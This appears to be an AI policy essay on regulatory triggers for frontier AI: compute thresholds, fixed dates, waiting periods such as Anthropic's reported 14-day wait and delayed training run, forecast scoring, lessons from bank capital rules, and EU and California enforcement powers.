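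A developer knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts, so a trigger based on computing power can fire early and needs no test of the finished model. But computing power is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse with time. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance on language tasks had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained just under a fixed limit could perform as well as one that needed eight times as much computing power two years earlier. A developer can also stay under the limit by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by having the model do more computation for each answer once it is in use. The limit also raises false alarms, because ordinary commercial models eventually pass it.

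These faults matter less if the trigger leads only to light requirements. In its 2025 advice on the US government's AI action plan, METR suggested using scale to decide when companies must report training runs and accept outside oversight, and capability to decide when they need stronger security. Scale is a crude measure, but it would only determine which companies get closer scrutiny, and the results of that scrutiny would determine which of them must pay for expensive safeguards.

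A fixed date needs no measurement. If a law requires stronger security from 1 January 2028, a company can't avoid the requirement by underestimating its models. But optimism can still affect which date lawmakers choose. In the earlier example, where a planner expected the crossing in month 21, a date set for that month would have been 10.2 months late. Lawmakers can also move the date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

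### Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training run

A waiting period starts from an event instead of a date. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research meant to improve later models. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the wait is meant as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves. Amodei suggested that a future law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen.

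The wait applies whether or not anyone thinks the model is dangerous, so nobody has to estimate the danger first. It gives evaluators time for a round of quick tests, but not for a laboratory trial. Somebody still has to judge which models advance the frontier and which research improves capabilities. A company could release many upgrades that each seem too small to count, even though 14 improvements of 5% would nearly double a model's ability. It could also use unfinished versions of a model before the wait begins.

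Lifland's group estimated how long such waits would delay AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. If Anthropic's 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the median delay would be about two weeks for AI that automates research and four weeks for AI that does white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The estimate for the longer wait assumes, generously, that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Both estimates come from a forecasting model with very wide ranges.

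Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. He said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. The delay therefore resembles a reversed burden of proof, though Anthropic imposed it on itself and judges when it has met the new standard.

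Lifland's group thinks this delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or perhaps slightly more. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so the run can use better methods when it starts. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These views are compatible because a six-week delay can be a real commercial sacrifice and give staff more time to secure that model's weights, while hardly changing when the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous capability.

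### Scoring forecasts afterwards

If a company had to publish its forecasts, other people could check them later. A standard way to do this is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Suppose a safety team believes there is a 40% chance the next model will pass a certain test. The team would expect a score of 0.24 if it published 40% and 0.36 if it published 5%, so the honest forecast does better.

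The difference is small, however. If understating the chance lets the company avoid a delay that would cost it $10 million, the fine would have to be about $82 million per point of score to make an honest estimate more profitable. Reputation could replace part of the fine, but only if customers or investors cared about the score.

Scoring forecasts also requires known outcomes, and nobody knows when a model really crossed a threshold. The questions therefore have to be about something observable, such as the next model's benchmark scores, its time horizon, or what a retest with better elicitation will find. A single company would build a track record slowly. If it gave a 10% chance to each of ten independent events that really had a 30% chance, three or more would happen 62% of the time. If 10% were correct, three or more would still happen 7% of the time. Such a result would be grounds for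 reasonable suspicion but would prove little. A regulator could learn more by pooling similar forecasts from many companies.

Penalties for misstatement may lead a company to publish vaguer estimates, because nobody can show that "low" was false. Liability for harm instead makes the company pay for more of the damage, whatever it said beforehand. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and that following AI regulations should not excuse them. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability is not enough on its own, partly because a large enough catastrophe would cost more than any company could pay.

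### What happened when banks estimated their own risks

Banking offers decades of evidence on if-then commitments that a government can enforce. A 1991 law requires American regulators to act when a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs its losses, falls below set levels. An "undercapitalized" bank must submit a recovery plan, usually within 45 days, and faces limits on its growth. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally must close it or take it over within 90 days. Congress wrote these rules after regulators let failing institutions stay open during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, at great cost to the public.

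The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the system in 2011. Regulators had used it ten times as often since 2008, but every bank that went through it for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. The losses, as a share of the banks' assets, were similar to those from failed banks that had never gone through it. The GAO concluded that capital is a lagging indicator, because bad loans, weak earnings and poor management usually appear before capital falls. By the time a bank hit the trigger, it was often beyond saving. Measures of loan quality and available cash helped predict failures and identified many of the banks that the capital trigger had missed.

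This comparison shows that a legally binding trigger can be late if it depends on the wrong measure. Silicon Valley Bank still counted as well capitalised shortly before it failed in March 2023. However, the comparison cannot show what would have happened without the rules, and most regulators told the GAO that the rules encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly.

Other rules let banks estimate the risk themselves. Under the Basel II agreement, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could use its own models, if supervisors approved them, to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital. In the Basel Committee's illustration for a typical corporate loan, reporting a 1% chance of default instead of 2% cuts the required capital by about a fifth.

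Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied what German banks did with this freedom. The banks moved their loans to the model-based rules in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the old and new rules. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the model-based rules defaulted more often than the others, although the banks had reported them as less risky. The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and didn't report it to their supervisors. Banks that had more to gain from underreporting risk did it more.

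In 2018 Matthew Plosser and João Santos found a similar bias in the United States using a different method. They compared the risk estimates that several banks gave for the same shared loan, and the banks with less capital gave lower estimates. Regulators could make the same comparison for AI by having several companies assess the same model.

Banks' trading desks also have their forecasts scored. They predict a daily loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. Under the Basel rules of 1996, five or more excesses in about 250 trading days could raise their capital requirement. An accurate model still has an 11% chance of failing this test. If losses exceed a model's prediction on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the model has a 44% chance of passing, so scoring misses many biased models even with 250 results a year.

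The comparison with AI holds for incentives. A bank and an AI developer both know more about their own risks than the regulator does, and both save money by reporting a low estimate. The comparison also holds for lagging indicators, because faster research shows up in test scores only after it has produced new models.

But banks have standard accounts and thousands of borrowers who either repay or default, while an AI developer may cross a given threshold only once, on a date nobody can determine. Regulators can also close a failing bank, sell its assets and compensate its depositors, but they cannot recall stolen model weights or undo an attack. If banks could understate their risks under these conditions, AI developers could probably do so more easily, though this doesn't show that they do.

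### Who can enforce a trigger now

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A panel of independent scientists has a legal role as an outside estimator, because it can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

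The Commission still bears part of the burden of proof, because its evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. That uncertainty is greatest for the research threshold, because a company can speed up its own research without selling anything.

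California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The law also protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, so one dissenting estimator can at least warn them. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue is above $500 million, a threshold that New York's RAISE Act also uses, according to Lawfare. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, but the maximum fine of $1 million is small compared with the value of releasing a leading model on time, and the law doesn't let the state stop a training run.

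Anthropic's next commitment would again be voluntary. The company says in its October roadmap that policies on dangerous models may need an addition on the speed of development. It aims to publish a framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), and will explain why if it decides not to. Amodei has also called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit. The postponed training run is also due to start in January 2027, and Anthropic alone will decide whether its safeguards are ready.
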